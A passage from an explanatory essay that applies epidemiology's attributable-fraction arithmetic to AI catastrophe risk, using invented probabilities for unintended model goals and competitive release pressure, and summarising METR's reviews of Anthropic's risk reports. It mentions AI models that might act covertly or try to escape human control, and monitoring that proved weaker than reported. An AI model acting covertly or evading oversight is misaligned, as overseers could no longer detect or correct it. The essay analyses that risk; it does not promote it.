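| Goals share | 90% | 10% |
| Pressure share | 80% | 10% |
| Sum of the shares | 170% | 20% |
| Joint attributable fraction | 98% | 98% |

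In the second set, each source's share is only 10%, yet removing both sources would end 98% of the risk. If neither source ever prevents a catastrophe, at least 78% of the risk comes from catastrophes that either source would have caused without the other. These count in neither share because removing only one source would not prevent them. The same is true of lung cancers for which smoking or asbestos alone would have been enough.

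A small share therefore does not show that a source is unimportant. Suppose a government considers one proposal to prevent unintended goals and another to make developers finish their tests. Either one alone would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, so the government might reject both if it assessed them separately. But once it had carried out one, the other would cut the risk from 9% to 0.2%.

Large shares narrow the range of possible joint fractions more than small ones do. If removing one source would end 90% of the risk, removing both would end at least 90%, unless removing the second creates new dangers. If each share is 10%, the joint fraction could be anywhere between 10% and 100%.

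### Judgements in place of death rates

Nobody can follow a few thousand worlds with hurried AI developers and a few thousand without, so every entry in the tables above would have to come from someone's judgement.

The evidence behind such judgements is thin. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra considers it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on them.

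The two shares would stay the same if all four probabilities were five times too high, or if the figure for the world with neither source were wrong. They do depend on the figure for both sources together. If that figure could be anything from 4% to 20% and the others stay as in the first set, the goals share ranges from 75% to 95%, the pressure share from 50% to 90%, and their sum from 125% to 185%. The shares add up to exactly 100% when the risk with both sources is 3%, which is the two single-source risks added together (2% + 1%). A forecaster who is sure only that the risk with both is above 3% can therefore conclude that the shares overlap, but not by how much.

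The researchers in the insulators' study knew that each man in the doubly exposed group had worked with asbestos and had smoked, but it may be unknown whether a new AI model has unintended goals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it does, and an independent 50% chance that its developer will be under pressure to release it early. Weighting the first set of probabilities by these chances gives an overall risk of 1.68%. Without unintended goals it would be 0.6%, and without pressure 0.56%. The goals share falls to 64% and the pressure share to 67%, so pressure now has the larger share, although unintended goals still raise the risk more when they are present. These shares are population attributable fractions, with chances in place of proportions of people.

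### When one source causes the other

The calculation assumes that removing the pressure would leave the model's goals unchanged. But a developer hurried by that pressure might also train its models badly, which might produce the unintended goals. Removing the pressure would then prevent some of those goals too.

Suppose that, in the world with both sources, there is a 50% chance that hurried training gave the model its goals. Without the pressure, the risk would be 2% if the goals remained and 0.2% if they did not, an average of 1.1%. The share due to pressure is therefore 89% instead of 80%, even though none of the four probabilities has changed. The 80% covers only the effect of letting the developer finish testing a model it has already trained.

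Diet and blood pressure raise the same problem, but epidemiologists can measure how diet affects blood pressure. For AI, we would also have to guess the equivalent effect.

### What removing competition would mean

The formal definition in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* refers to what would have happened if "we had somehow intervened" on the risk factors. For cigarettes, "somehow" leaves little unspecified, because it is fairly clear what it means for a man never to have smoked. The word is much vaguer when applied to competition between AI developers, which could end or ease in several ways. The figures below are also invented, and each change starts from a risk of 10% over ten years.

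| Change | Risk afterwards (invented) | Share attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer must finish an agreed set of tests before release | 2% | 80% |
| All developers pause for a year and then race again | 7% | 30% |
| One careful developer stops competing | 11% | −10% |

Some people in the industry hold a view that implies the result in the last row. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defends competing at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post often critical of the company, reprints this defence. If Amodei is right, the risk could rise when a company like his drops out. It could fall if he is wrong, because the others would have one less rival to keep up with.

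*DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing AI development. The signatories want the technical and governance tools that would make deliberate pacing possible. Those tools could be used for a long pause, a short pause or a permanent limit on the speed of development, each of which would reduce the risk by a different amount.

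Gonçalves and Suzuki make an assumption that epidemiologists call "consistency", which means that a person whose exposure is at a certain level has the same outcome they would have if someone had set it to that level. This is doubtful when the exposure can reach the same level in different ways. A developer might face little pressure because the law protects it from rivals, or because it has already beaten them all, and the two situations could carry very different risks.

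It is also unclear what counts as removing unintended goals. Levine points out that the attributable fraction is the share of cases that would be prevented if the exposed group's risk fell to that of the unexposed group, which could happen without removing the exposure. A developer might get the same reduction by confining a model so tightly that its goals hardly mattered. The share due to goals would still be 90%, but that figure would be no reason to prefer better training over better confinement.

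The sources of AI risk also vary in degree. So does smoking, but researchers can count cigarettes, and zero is a natural baseline. Pressure to release a model has no agreed unit, and there may always be some of it. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, a study of UK Biobank health records, gives the formula for a more flexible measure, used by the World Health Organization, that compares the actual distribution of an exposure with an alternative one.

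For example, suppose a model with unintended goals carries a risk of 10% if the developer skips all the remaining tests, 4% if it runs half of them and 2% if it runs them all. If skipping all and running half are equally likely, the average risk is 7%. A new rule that made running half and running all equally likely would lower the average to 3%. The share of the original risk attributable to not having the rule is therefore (7 − 3)/7, or 57%. Ensuring that every test was run would remove 71% of the original risk, so the rule would achieve most of the reduction possible through testing.

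### What invented numbers can show

These problems are serious for anyone who wants to know the true share of AI risk due to competition. They matter much less for checking an argument, because the arithmetic holds for any four probabilities that describe the same outcome over the same period and that one person could believe all at once.

For example, in the first set of probabilities, 90% of the risk depends on unintended goals, yet ending the pressure for early release prevents 80% of the risk. It is therefore wrong to infer from the 90% that ending the pressure can prevent at most 10%. The probabilities are made up, but one possible case is enough for a counterexample.

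The calculation can also show when a forecaster's estimates conflict. A forecaster might say that preventing unintended goals would remove 90% of the risk, and that preventing both the goals and the pressure would remove only 70%. These estimates are consistent only if easing the pressure would add risk in a world without unintended goals. The forecaster should either explain that added risk or change one of the estimates.

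Which of the two sets of probabilities is closer to the truth depends on whether a well-tested model with unintended goals would usually be harmless or usually disastrous. We cannot settle that by arithmetic, because it is a question about AI systems and the tests people run on them.

### When safety depends mostly on one factor

The same care applies when people credit safety to particular factors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in the previous rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026). To support this rating, Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave.

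METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based this relatively lightweight review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

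METR explained why it believed the risk was low, but did not estimate what share of the safety was due to each factor. Comparing four groups still helps to show what follows from its reasoning. The table below again uses invented numbers. A model has either limited or high capabilities, and its safeguards are either on or off. The two columns show two possibilities for how good the safeguards are.

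| Situation | Risk if the safeguards are weak | Risk if the safeguards are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capabilities, safeguards on | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Limited capabilities, safeguards off | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| High capabilities, safeguards on | 8% | 0.5% |
| High capabilities, safeguards off | 10% | 10% |

While capabilities are limited, the risk is 0.1% whether the safeguards are strong or weak, and switching them off would add only 0.1 percentage points. A low risk today is therefore not evidence that the safeguards are either strong or weak. METR had a separate reason to doubt them, because examples left out of the public report suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than it had appeared. As capabilities grow, the risk rises to 0.5% if the safeguards are strong and to 8% if they are weak. Anthropic is working hard to increase capabilities, so their current limits are a strange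 thing to depend on.

METR had relied on limited capability before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model could not do very much. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research was very low. Later evidence had shown that the model was not capable enough, but METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's own report inadequate.

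This kind of reassurance is becoming harder to get. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

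Experience with a model in use can fill some of the gap. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions to be very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. But a developer gets this evidence only after releasing the model, too late to help decide whether to release it. It is also weak evidence about a more capable successor. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

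### What a usable claim has to state

Cotra complains that AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that others could verify or show to be false. A claim about the share of risk due to one source would be easier to check if it stated five things:

- the source
- the change that the speaker imagines making to it
- what stays the same when that change happens
- the outcome and the period
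- whether shares for different sources may overlap

"Most AI risk comes from competition" states only the first, and does that vaguely. With the invented numbers from the first set, a usable version would be:

"The chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a million people in the next ten years would fall from 10% to 2% if every developer of the most advanced models had to finish an agreed set of safety tests before release, and the models' goals and abilities stayed the same. We therefore attribute 80% of this risk to unfinished testing. Some of that 80% may also be due to other causes."

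This is much longer, but people who disagree can now say which number they would change. One critic might doubt that developers would follow the rule. Another might object that hurried training also affects a model's goals, so ending the hurry altogether would prevent more than 80%.

Even a well-stated share is not enough to decide where to spend money. A funder needs to know how much each programme would reduce the risk and how much it would cost. In the first set of probabilities, preventing unintended goals would cut the risk by 9 percentage points and finishing the tests would cut it by 8. If the first cost $90 billion and the second $8 billion, finishing the tests would reduce the risk ten times as much per dollar, despite its smaller share. Once the tests were finished, preventing unintended goals would cut the risk by only 1.8 points instead of 9.

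In the second set, where each share is 10%, suppose each programme costs $10 billion. Funding either one alone would reduce the risk by 0.1 points per billion dollars, while funding both would reduce it by 0.49 points per billion. A funder who compared the programmes one at a time would miss the best option, which is to fund both.
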